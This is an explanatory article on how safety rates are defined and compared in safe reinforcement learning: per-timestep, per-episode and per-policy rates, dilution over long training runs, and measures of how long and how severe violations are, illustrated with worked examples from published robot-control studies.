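# Safety rates in reinforcement learning and how to compare percentages close to 100%

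## Safe reinforcement learning and the counting of violations

A safety rate is the percentage of time that a learning system follows the safety rules of its task. The measure comes from safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by trial and error and must avoid certain harms, either during or after training. Researchers calculate it by dividing the number of unsafe moments by the number of moments in which the system acted, then subtracting the result from 100%.

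### Agents, episodes and training runs

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is a program that learns to control something, such as a robot, a game character or a cooling plant. Time is divided into discrete *timesteps*. At each timestep the agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is high when the action served the task. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or more adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end or a time limit.

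Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), is a standard example. In one task, a small robot has to reach a series of goal positions on a floor scattered with danger zones and fragile objects. Every episode lasts 1,000 timesteps, and the software rearranges the floor at random between episodes. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million timesteps, or 10,000 episodes, and repeated each experiment three times. Each repetition is a *training run*, one complete training of an agent from one random initialisation. Researchers also call it a *seed*, after the number that starts the random number generator.

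The policy changes during training, so the agent may behave quite differently in episode 9,000 than in episode 10. To measure how good the policy is at a given point, researchers freeze it (stop updating it) and run it for more episodes. A safety figure can therefore describe either the training run, including early mistakes, or the evaluation of a *frozen policy*.

### A cost beside the reward

Reward measures success at the task. Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second number, the *cost*, to measure harm. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 at any timestep in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, and 0 at all other timesteps. A timestep with a cost of 1 is a *violation*.

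The usual mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action. The constrained kind, as Achiam, Held and colleagues explain in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost and episodes of H timesteps, the problem that Ray and colleagues posed is to find the policy that will

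maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d

where r and c are the reward and the cost at each timestep. E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways in which chance could make an episode turn out, and d is a limit that the designer chooses. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, so a policy satisfies the constraint if it commits on average no more than 25 violations in an episode of 1,000 timesteps. Achiam and colleagues use a discounted sum instead, in which later timesteps count for less.

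Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation, but the right size for the penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the agents committed a very large number of violations. With a weight of 5, they committed few but never learned to earn any reward. When the designer sets a limit on how much harm is tolerable, the algorithm searches for the weight that achieves it.

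A limit on expected cost still permits violations, and they can be spread unevenly across episodes. A policy that commits 50 violations in half of its episodes and none in the other half averages 25 per episode, so it exactly meets a limit of 25. The limit applies only to the average. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit, it guarantees nothing about any single trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

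A limit on expected cost is too weak for some equipment. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) considers datacentre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their thresholds at all times, and rejects constraints in expectation as unsuitable for such uses. It requires the constraints to hold in every state the agent visits, from the start of training. The two requirements coincide in one special case, when the limit d on expected cost is 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every cost is zero (events of probability zero aside), which rules out violations in any state. *AutoCost* (2023) uses this point to connect the two traditions. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead limits the agent's probability of ever breaking the safety rule to a small ε chosen by the designer.

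### Why violations during training matter

Violations in a simulator harm nothing. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) remarks that people who train agents on Atari video games do not care if those agents die millions of times while mastering a game. A physical machine, however, can be damaged during training. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026), a platform for learning directly on hardware, gradually wore holes in its own feet as it learned. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that real systems do not have separate environments for training and evaluation. All the data come from the one real system, exploratory actions have real consequences, and the agent has to behave safely throughout learning.

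Trial and error makes this hard because an agent without prior knowledge learns that an action is harmful by taking it or a similar one. The agent may keep taking the action even after learning that it is harmful. Saunders and colleagues gave some agents very large penalties for catastrophic actions without blocking those actions, and the agents continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate. In the game Pong, this happened because the agents periodically forgot what they had learned and had to learn it again.

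Methods that reach zero violations use knowledge from outside the counted runs. Dalal and colleagues first collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They fitted a model to these episodes to predict how an action changes a quantity such as the distance to a wall, then used it to correct each unsafe action by the smallest possible amount. On four simulated tasks, with ten runs each, they counted no violations. This count excludes the random episodes, which could also end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues would answer that operators of real plants often already have such logs, recorded with a backup controller ready to take over.

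Much of the evidence about safety in training still comes from simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026), for instance, aims to reduce the falls that damage walking robots in training, but the falls it counts are simulated. Such a count is indirect evidence of what a method would do to real equipment, and its value depends on how faithful the simulator is.

### From cost curves to the cost rate

Early papers on safe deep reinforcement learning had no common measure of safety. Achiam and colleagues plotted average cost against training iteration and compared the curves by eye. Their method's cost stayed close to the limit, while a rival method's cost spiked partway through training.

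Saunders and colleagues defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, and plotted their cumulative number. A human blocked every catastrophic action for the first 4.5 hours of training, and then a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over. Without any intervention, the count passed ten thousand in each game. Dalal and colleagues also counted cumulative violations, but in separate evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. Each evaluation episode stopped at its first violation, so their totals are numbers of failed episodes.

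When Ray and colleagues reviewed these practices in 2019, they found no agreed way to compare methods. They sided with counting and asked for a measure of *regret*. In learning theory, regret is the price of having had to learn: what the learner lost along the way, compared with one that had behaved as desired from the beginning. They wanted the measure to cover all of the agent's actual experience, and not just its behaviour in separate tests. Their proposal was the *cost rate*:

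cost rate = sum of all costs in training ÷ total number of timesteps in training

Ray and colleagues called their choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and argued for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike a total, the rate allows a comparison between runs of different lengths. It also includes every cost, while a rival measure would include only costs above the limit. Ray and colleagues reasoned that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not the limit allowed for them. The rate is also easy to relate to the constraint, because multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode. With episodes of 1,000 timesteps and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode in training was within the limit.

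They also conceded that a very long run can dilute a bad start, and that a run whose costs swing up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one, though the unstable run is plainly worse. They meant the cost rate to be used alongside the reward and the cost per episode, which their protocol also records. An agent that fails the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it. The cost rate is used only to compare agents that satisfy the constraint, after equal amounts of training. One such agent beats another if it does better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

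Safety Gym relied on a software component that stopped receiving updates after 2021, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and enlarged the collection in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Researchers also use measures other than the cost rate. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) uses the total cost since training began as its main criterion, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) plots a running total of violations.

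*CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, measures the average overshoot above the cost limit during training, the kind of measure that Ray and colleagues argued against. Suppose the limit is 25, and one run has a cost of 20 in every episode while another has a cost of 5. Neither exceeds the limit, so both get a perfect score of zero. With episodes of 1,000 timesteps, their cost rates are 0.020 and 0.005. Overshoot is the better measure if harm below the limit doesn't matter. But if each violation is a knock to a robot, overshoot ignores a fourfold difference in the number of knocks.

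### From the cost rate to the safety rate

When every cost is either 0 or 1, the sum of the costs is simply the number of violations. Call it V, and let T be the number of timesteps. The cost rate is then V/T, which is the *violation rate*, and the remaining T − V timesteps were safe:

safety rate = (T − V)/T = 1 − V/T = 1 − cost rate

A run exactly at the Safety Gym limit has a cost rate of 0.025, so its safety rate is 97.5% per timestep. Over 10 million timesteps, that amounts to 250,000 violations.

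When costs are graded, the total cost no longer equals the number of violations. In one of the most popular formulations, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the cost can take any value from 0 to 1. Five timesteps with a cost of 0.2 each have a total cost of 1, but they count as five violations if any positive cost is a violation. For the velocity tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues describe a cost computed from the agent's speed, so one minus the average cost is not the share of timesteps that were safe.

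The identity can also fail when there are several constraints. Safety Gym can report the total cost as a sum over all kinds of unsafe contact, or as an indicator that is 1 if any of them occurred. A robot that enters a danger zone and knocks over a vase in the same timestep receives a cost of 2 under the sum and 1 under the indicator, and only the indicator preserves the identity. Ray and colleagues used the indicator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend also keeping a separate count for each constraint, which helps an engineer see what is going wrong. Adding up the separate rates, however, counts the robot's one bad timestep twice.

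Published cost rates may also be normalised. In their summary tables, Ray and colleagues divided each cost rate by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that they ran without constraints. The 0.245 they list for a constrained version of PPO therefore means about a quarter of the unconstrained cost rate, and subtracting it from 1 does not give a safety rate.

Where the identity does hold, good methods all score close to 100%. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which raised the share of frames without a death from 99.5% to 99.99%. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 99.88% for one method and 99.96% for another on the same task, though these are shares of safe policies, not of timesteps. If two methods have safety rates of 99.5% and 99.9% per timestep over the whole of training, and episodes last 1,000 timesteps, the rates differ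 by only 0.4 percentage points, but the first method averages five violations per episode and the second averages one. Both methods are well below a limit of 25 and both fail a requirement of zero violations, so neither standard can distinguish them.

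## Choosing what to count: timesteps, episodes or policies

Researchers calculate safety rates over timesteps, episodes, policies or regions of possible inputs, and the same agent can score very differently depending on which they count. They use at least five such rates. In the formulas below, V and T are again the numbers of violations and timesteps in all of training. Vᵢ is the number of violations in episode i, Hᵢ is the length of that episode, and n is the number of episodes. K is the number of successive policies the agent had during training.

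| Rate | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Safe timesteps in training | 1 − V/T | For what share of its training time did the agent behave safely? |
| Safe timesteps in an episode | 1 − Vᵢ/Hᵢ, averaged over episodes | For what share of an episode does a given policy behave safely? |
| Safe episodes | episodes with Vᵢ = 0, divided by n | How often does an attempt at the task go by without any violation? |
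| Safe policies | policies with an estimated cost within the limit, divided by K | How often during training did the agent have a policy that met the constraint? |
| Verified share | volume of the inputs for which a property holds, divided by the volume of all inputs considered | In what share of a set of situations would the policy choose a permitted action? |

### Timesteps in training and in testing

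The share of safe timesteps in training is one minus the cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed. Anyone can compute it from a paper that gives the numbers of violations and timesteps. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift objects out of containers and counted a violation whenever the arm touched the container. They list the violations out of 50,000 training timesteps. On one task, a standard algorithm called SAC averaged 756 violations and their method averaged 7, so the safety rates are 1 − 756/50,000 = 98.488% and 1 − 7/50,000 = 99.986%. On another task, their method averaged 10 violations and a rival called PARROT averaged 13, which gives 99.980% and 99.974%. The 50,000 timesteps don't include the data that their method learned from beforehand, which was 1,000,000 timesteps of scripted attempts with labels on the unsafe ones.

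Some papers report only the numerator of the rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), for example, plots cumulative violations over the whole run, so readers need T to calculate the rate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, report one figure for training and another for the finished policy. Their software, SafeRL-Kit, uses costs of 0 and 1. Its "total cost rate" is the cost rate of Ray and colleagues, and its "episodic cost rate" covers a test episode:

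episodic cost rate = cost signals in a test episode ÷ length of the episode

They ran five safe learning methods and one unconstrained algorithm, TD3, on six simulated tasks with five seeds each. In the task called Stabilization, a cart has to keep a pole upright without letting it swing too fast. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot runs along an avenue and has to stay below a maximum speed. These are the average cost rates on both tasks, in per cent:

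| Method | Stabilization, episodic | Stabilization, total | SpeedLimit, episodic | SpeedLimit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL | 0.00 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| FAC | 0.02 | 2.07 | 1.07 | 1.85 |
| Lagrangian | 0.03 | 9.05 | 27.17 | 8.01 |
| Recovery RL | 0.10 | 16.63 | 15.10 | 8.25 |
| Safety Layer | 6.98 | 18.27 | 12.73 | 8.00 |
| TD3 (unconstrained) | 12.89 | 20.01 | 95.34 | 62.56 |

On Stabilization, FAC and the Lagrangian method are equally safe for practical purposes in testing, with safety rates of 99.98% and 99.97%. Over the whole of training, their rates are 97.93% and 90.95%, because the Lagrangian method committed more than four times as many violations. This difference hardly matters to someone who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy, but it would matter a great deal if the training took place on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues wanted a safe final policy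 and accepted some violations in training, so the episodic rate matters more for their purpose.

On SpeedLimit, by contrast, most of the violation rates were higher in testing than in training. TD3 broke the speed limit in 62.56% of its training timesteps but in 95.34% of its test timesteps. The robot earns more reward by running faster, and presumably it was slow before it had learned to run. Three of the safe methods have total cost rates of about 8%, but their episodic rates range from 12.73% to 27.17% (the highest, for the Lagrangian method, has a confidence interval of ±14 points). The total cost rate can therefore make a finished policy look either safer or less safe than it is.

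When episodes differ in length, averaging their cost rates can give a different result from pooling their timesteps. Suppose one episode ends after 10 timesteps with a violation in the last one, and another runs for 1,000 timesteps without any. Their cost rates are 10% and 0%, which average 5%. Pooled, the episodes contain one violation in 1,010 timesteps, or about 0.1%. Averaging gives every episode the same weight, whereas pooling weights episodes by their length. Authors should state which method they used unless all their episodes have the same length, since the two results are then equal.

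### Episodes without a violation

An episode is safe if it contains no violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) calls the share of safe episodes the "safety probability", while *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) plots the probability of entering an unsafe state, both during training and for the final policy.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) ends each simulated episode at the first safety failure, such as a walking robot falling or a robot arm toppling the block it is pushing. Each episode then contains at most one failure, so the average number of failures per episode equals the probability that an episode fails. The paper's method is designed to keep this probability below a limit, which is 0.03 in the main experiments.

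The share of safe timesteps is a poor measure for a task like this. Episodes in these experiments last 500 timesteps unless a failure cuts them short. Suppose a robot falls in half of its episodes, on average after 250 timesteps. In 100 episodes it takes 50 × 500 + 50 × 250 = 37,500 timesteps and falls 50 times, so 99.87% of its timesteps are safe. If it falls in only 3 episodes out of 100, again after 250 timesteps on average, the figure rises to 99.994%, a difference of only about 0.13 percentage points.

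### Converting a timestep rate into an episode rate

When episodes continue after a violation, the share of safe episodes depends on how the violations are spread across episodes. For example, if 100 episodes of 1,000 timesteps contain 100 violations in total, 99.9% of the timesteps are safe. The share of safe episodes is 99% if all the violations occur in one episode, but 0% if each episode has one.

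An exact formula connects the two rates for episodes of equal length. Let v be the violation rate per timestep, H the length of an episode, u the share of unsafe episodes, and m the average number of violations in an unsafe episode. The average number of violations per episode is Hv, and it is also um, so

u = Hv/m

In the example, Hv is 1. If one episode has all the violations, m is 100 and u is 1%. If every episode has one violation, m is 1 and u is 100%. An unsafe episode contains between 1 and H violations, so u is always between v and Hv. When v is 0.1% and H is 1,000, those bounds are 0.1% and 100%, so readers can infer almost nothing about the share of safe episodes from the timestep rate alone. They can convert v to u if a paper also reports m.

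Without m, a reader has to make an assumption. The simplest is independence: every timestep has the same probability p of a violation, whatever happened at the other timesteps. A single timestep is then safe with probability 1 − p. For an episode to be safe, all H timesteps must be safe, and under independence the probabilities multiply:

P(safe episode) = (1 − p)ᴴ ≈ e^(−pH)

The approximation on the right is close when p is small. With p = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the result is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368, so a safety rate of 99.9% per timestep leaves about 37% of episodes safe. The same calculation for other rates gives:

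| Safe timesteps | Safe episodes of 100 timesteps | Safe episodes of 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Under independence, methods with timestep rates of 99.5% and 99.9% are 36 percentage points apart in their shares of safe 1,000-timestep episodes.

The length of an episode matters as much as the rate, so a share of safe episodes means little without it. In many tasks, the length is just a time limit that the designer picked. Cutting the limit from 1,000 timesteps to 100 would raise the share of safe episodes from 37% to 90% without changing how the agent behaves at each timestep. *SPoRt* (2025) plots the probability of a violation against episode length to help choose a maximum length.

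Independence is usually a bad assumption because violations come in clusters. A robot that has driven into a danger zone is often still inside it at the next timestep. Suppose that each visit to a danger zone lasts 20 timesteps. The 100 violations in the example then come from five visits, an average of 0.05 per episode. If the visits are independent, e^(−0.05), or about 95%, of the episodes are safe.

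Violations can also cluster because some episodes are more dangerous than others, for example when the floor plan is harder or the policy is still early in training. If an agent commits violations in 1% of its timesteps during the first tenth of training and never again, its safety rate over all of training is 99.9% per timestep, the same as before, but at least 90% of its episodes are safe.

Both kinds of clustering concentrate the violations in fewer episodes, so the independence formula tends to underestimate the share of safe episodes. It can also overestimate it. For example, a robot that clips the same doorpost once in every attempt has a timestep rate of 99.9% but no safe episodes. Anyone with access to the training log can count the safe episodes directly.

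### Policies that met the limit

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts policies. It aims for an algorithm that returns a safe policy no matter when someone stops it, so the current policy needs to be safe at each point in training. The algorithm, RL-SGF, runs its current policy for N episodes, sums the discounted constraint costs in each episode, and averages the sums. The policy counts as safe if this average is zero or less. RL-SGF then updates the policy and repeats the process.

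The experiments used two simulated robots that had to reach a target among five obstacles. One could move in any direction (a "single integrator"), and the other had to steer (a "differential drive"). The first was trained through 1,500 policies with 100 episodes for each, and the second through 4,000 policies with 200 episodes for each. The comparison included CPO, the constrained method of Achiam and colleagues, and a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight of the safety penalty as it learns. The shares of safe policies, averaged over five seeds, were:

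| Method | Single integrator | Differential drive |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, initial weight 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, initial weight 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

On the single integrator, five runs of 1,500 policies make 7,500. If every method went through the same number of policies, CPO had 9 unsafe ones and RL-SGF had 3. On the differential drive, CPO had 56 out of 20,000 and RL-SGF had 34. The single integrator began with a policy that pushed it away from obstacles, while the differential drive began with a random policy that was typically unsafe. Some of the differential drive's unsafe policies therefore occurred while it was recovering from a bad start.

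A policy can count as safe in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* and still collide with obstacles. The constraint cost of a timestep inside an obstacle is 1 − β, where β is a small number that the designer chooses. Outside the obstacles the cost is slightly negative, but never below −β. For the single integrator β was 0.01, so 99 timesteps far from any obstacle can offset one timestep of collision. The paper guarantees that, with almost no discounting, a policy within the cost limit completes an episode of T timesteps without a collision with probability at least 1 − βT.

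With T = 50 and β = 0.01, that probability is 50%. For the differential drive, β was 0.05, so 1 − βT is −1.5 and the bound guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and the published maps of RL-SGF's single-integrator policies show movement away from the obstacles. But 99.96% of policies can count as safe even if a much lower share of episodes is safe.

The count also depends on cost estimates from N episodes per policy, so a policy whose true cost is just above zero can have an estimate below zero by chance, or the reverse. RL-SGF still had fewer than 0.4% unsafe policies with N = 10, and none with N = 400. A larger N also gives the algorithm better information for its updates, so more accurate counting is not the only cause of the improvement.

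### Verified shares of the input space

The other four rates come from running the agent. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) derives a rate from the policy network itself. It starts with a *property*, a rule about what the network should output for a certain range of inputs. For example, one robot, which navigates with 19 distance readings, should turn right if there is an obstacle close by on its left and another in front, wherever the target is.

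The inputs that fit the description form a region. The procedure cuts this region into smaller and smaller boxes until the property clearly holds or clearly fails in each box, then adds up the sizes of the boxes. The "safe rate" is the percentage of the region, not of timesteps, in which the property holds, and the "violation rate" is the percentage of the region in which it fails.

Corsi and colleagues judged each box by feeding a sample of its points through the network and taking the lowest and highest outputs as the range. A formal verifier instead computes a range that is certain to contain every output, but this range can be far too wide. In one comparison, the true range had a width of 0.0091, while the verifier Neurify computed 11 and sampling 20 points gave 0.0063. Because sampling can miss the extremes, the method is only "semi-formal" and does not prove anything. On a standard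 benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's safe rates were within 1% of the formal ones, and it was on average more than five times as fast.

This kind of safe rate gives equal weight to every point in the region. Corsi and colleagues point out that it is not the true probability of a violation, because some situations arise much more often than others. If a property fails in 1% of the region but the robot spends half its time in that 1%, the safe rate is 99% even though the robot violates the property half the time.

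In five training runs for each of three tasks, the safe rate was high at the start, when the agents had learned nothing. Corsi and colleagues attribute this to agents that stood still or stayed close to where they began. As the agents learned, the safe rate followed a similar trend to their reward or success rate. In the navigation task, it then fell at around epoch 25,000, as the network learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The robot still reached its targets, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the change. Similar behaviour appeared late in training in a robot arm task, but not in a simple pole-balancing task.

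### Matching the rate to the harm

If a single event destroys the machine or kills someone, the share of safe episodes is the natural measure for a finished policy. For an agent that learns on the real machine, this measure may still overstate safety, because training consists of many episodes. Suppose one episode in 10,000 ends in a fatal failure, independently of the others. The share of safe episodes is 99.99%, but a training run of 10,000 episodes has only a 37% chance of avoiding failure (0.9999^10,000). The relevant figure is then the share of training runs without a failure.

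Timesteps are the right unit to count when damage comes from accumulated wear. The robot in *The Open Ant* wore through its feet gradually, and that kind of damage depends more on the total amount of contact than on how it is divided between episodes. The total number of violations is the violation rate multiplied by the number of timesteps, so the comparison has to include the length of training. An agent with a safety rate of 99.9% over 10 million timesteps commits 10,000 violations. One with a rate of 99.5% over 1 million timesteps commits 5,000, and causes less wear if each violation does the same damage. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between types of constraint. They consider a limit on the total cost of an episode suitable for energy consumption and the overuse of resources, and a limit at every timestep indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

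When a policy has to meet a formal requirement, what to count depends on how the requirement is worded. If it limits average cost, the share of policies within the limit measures how consistently a training process met it. If a rule has to hold in every situation of a certain kind, anything less than 100% is a breach, and no number of safe test episodes can establish compliance, since they may have missed the situation in which the rule fails. Formal verification can measure how much of the input region breaks the rule and can in principle prove that none of it does. The proof covers only the rule as written, so a robot that always turns right when there are obstacles on its left and in front, as the rule requires, may still hit something on its right.

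## What an average over the whole of training hides

A safety rate over the whole of training depends on how long the training lasts. Suppose an agent commits 5,000 violations in its first million timesteps and none afterwards. Its safety rate is 99.5% if the researchers stop after one million timesteps and 99.95% if they continue to ten million, even though the agent commits the same number of violations in both cases.

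### Dilution by run length

Once the violations stop, V stays the same while T keeps growing, so the violation rate V/T shrinks. For the agent in the example:

| Timesteps so far | Violations so far | Safety rate over the whole run | Safety rate in the latest million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 million | 5,000 | 99.75% | 100% |
| 5 million | 5,000 | 99.9% | 100% |
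| 10 million | 5,000 | 99.95% | 100% |
| 50 million | 5,000 | 99.99% | 100% |

An agent like this can reach any safety rate below 100% if researchers train it for long enough. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they proposed the cost rate.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar theoretical guarantee. The algorithm's policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. After that, with a probability that the designer can set close to 1, it runs only safe policies. The violation in each early episode is at most a fixed amount, so the total has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the run. This bound is a strong result, but the average violation per episode approaches zero as the run gets longer, no matter how much harm the estimation phase did.

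Dilution can also make the agent with more violations look safer, as in the earlier comparison between runs of 10 million and 1 million timesteps. Comparing agents after the same number of timesteps avoids this. That is easy within a single paper, and *CRAX* trains every method for 500 million timesteps, but training lengths vary widely across papers. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which also reports the cost rate over training, records its results after 2 million timesteps, while Ray and colleagues used 10 million for their simpler robots. An agent that commits most of its violations early would get a lower safety rate from the shorter run, even if the task were identical.

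Even when two agents have equal training budgets, their ranking may depend on the budget the researchers choose. Suppose a second agent steadily commits 1,000 violations per million timesteps, while the first has only its 5,000 early violations. After one million timesteps, the steady agent has the higher safety rate, 99.9% against 99.5%. After five million, both have 99.9%. After ten million, the steady agent still has 99.9%, but the other has reached 99.95%. The steady agent is therefore the better choice for a short training run, and the other is better for a machine that will keep learning for years.

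### Counts, stages and curves

A cumulative count of violations can only rise or stay level, so later safe steps don't dilute it. On a plot of the count against timesteps, the slope at any point is the current violation rate. A reader can also find the safety rate for any budget of T timesteps by reading off the count V at T and computing 1 − V/T.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to successes. It keeps running totals of the training attempts that reached the goal and of those that did so without violating any constraint. The slopes of these totals are the "goal rate" and the "safe goal rate", which the paper smooths by averaging over the latest 20,000 timesteps.

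A window of that length is rather short for rates near 100%. It would contain about 20 violations at a safety rate of 99.9% but only about two at 99.99%, and each additional violation would lower the rate in the window by 0.005 percentage points. The curve would fluctuate even if the agent's behaviour never changed. Longer windows give a steadier curve but take longer to show a change.

Another option is to divide training into stages and give a rate for each. This shows whether safety improved or worsened during training, which the overall rate does not. An agent that commits no violations for nine million timesteps and then 5,000 in the tenth million also has an overall rate of 99.95%. Its rate for the final million is only 99.5%, which anyone planning to deploy the final policy needs to know.

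Violations are more common at the start of training. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns which actions are permissible and blocks the others. In the paper's plots, the share of episodes with a violation is higher in the early stages, when the component that judges the actions is still untrained, and then drops rapidly to nearly zero.

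Some researchers exclude early training. *CSPO* (2026) defines its violation frequency as the share of training epochs in which the average episode cost was above the limit, counting only epochs after the first 30% of the training budget. This is a reasonable way to check whether a method is stable once it has learned the basics, but it would be a bad way to choose a method for training on a real robot, because violations during the first 30% can also damage the robot.

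In a changing environment, the periods after each change may matter most. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to merge into simulated traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching. The proposed method reduced violations mainly in short windows after a switch, so an average over the whole run would understate its effect in those windows. In the standard setting, however, the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every timestep. Each traffic pattern therefore lasted about two timesteps on average, and windows longer than a few timesteps would cover most of the run. Rarer switches would make it easier to distinguish the periods just after a switch from the rest of the run.

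### Long violations and scattered ones

The safety rate is the same whether 20 violations come one after another or far apart. For some equipment the spacing makes no difference. But a motor that overheats for 20 timesteps in a row may burn out, even if it could have cooled down between violations that were far apart.

The *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC, measures how long violations last. It is estimated by finding the length of the longest unbroken run of timesteps with violations in each episode, which is 0 if there are none, and averaging these lengths over episodes.

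Here are three imaginary agents with two episodes of ten timesteps each, where 1 marks a violation:

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Safety rate | Longest stretches | EMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0111100000 | 0000000000 | 80% | 4 and 0 | 2 |
| B | 0100100000 | 1000001000 | 80% | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 0101010000 | 1001000100 | 70% | 1 and 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same safety rate, but A's EMCC is twice B's. C has a lower safety rate than A, which is worse, but also a lower EMCC, which is better. C may be the better choice if damage builds up during an unbroken violation, but A is better if each violation does separate damage.

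EMCC also misses some differences between agents. It uses only the longest stretch of violations in each episode, so an agent with one stretch of four violations scores the same as an agent with five such stretches. Averaging over episodes can also hide a very long stretch. For example, over 100 episodes of 1,000 timesteps, one agent might commit 100 violations in a single stretch and no others, while another commits one violation in every episode. Both have an EMCC of 1 and a safety rate of 99.9%. The longest stretch in the whole run distinguishes them, because it is 100 violations for the first agent and 1 for the second.

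Timesteps can also differ in length between robots. In *CRAX*, a timestep lasts 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot and 0.05 seconds for the four-legged one, so one second of continuous contact counts as 125 consecutive violations for the first and 20 for the second. Stretches of violations should be converted to seconds before they are compared across robots.

*CSPO* measures duration on a much larger scale. Its "time to safety" runs from the epoch in which the average cost first exceeds the limit to the epoch in which it is back within the limit. This measure would distinguish a method with many brief lapses from one with a single long lapse, even if both spent the same share of epochs above the limit.

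### Mild violations and severe ones

A cost of 0 or 1 shows whether a limit was broken but not by how much. If a temperature must stay below 100 degrees, 101 degrees and 150 degrees both count as one violation. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) notes this problem with its own binary costs, so it reports both the average amount by which its constraints were exceeded and the share of time they were exceeded.

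Severity can also refer to the total cost of an episode. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports three figures for training: the share of episodes whose total cost exceeded the limit, the average excess in those episodes, and the average cost of all episodes. Suppose the limit is 25. One agent has episode costs of 20, 20, 20 and 45, and another has 26, 26, 26 and 27. Both average 26.25, so if episodes last 1,000 timesteps and each timestep has a cost of 0 or 1, both agents have a safety rate of 97.375%. But the first agent exceeded the limit in one of its four episodes, by 20, and the second exceeded it in all four, by an average of 1.25.

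The average excess can rise when an agent becomes safer, because its denominator includes only the episodes over the limit. If the second agent brought its three episodes at 26 down to 25, its average excess would rise from 1.25 to 2.

When nearly every episode is safe, the worst case becomes more informative. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the policies from ten training runs on 1,000 episodes each. It reports the share of all 10,000 episodes that were safe, the largest violation in any episode, and the lowest safety rate of any run. If nine runs had no unsafe episodes and the tenth had 100, the overall safety rate would be 99% and the lowest rate of any run would be 90%.

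Methods can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by their average or their peak over training. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) measured reward and cost per 1,000 timesteps while a simulated robot learned to navigate, then calculated the ratio of average reward to average cost and the ratio of maximum reward to maximum cost. It tested three versions of a method in which a recovery policy takes over when an action looks dangerous. The version with an auxiliary reward based on a sigmoid function had the highest ratio of averages (2.675) but the lowest ratio of maxima (1.054). The version without any auxiliary reward had ratios of 2.564 and 1.232. These figures are averages of five runs, and they aren't pure measures of safety because reward affects both ratios.

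### States that are often unsafe

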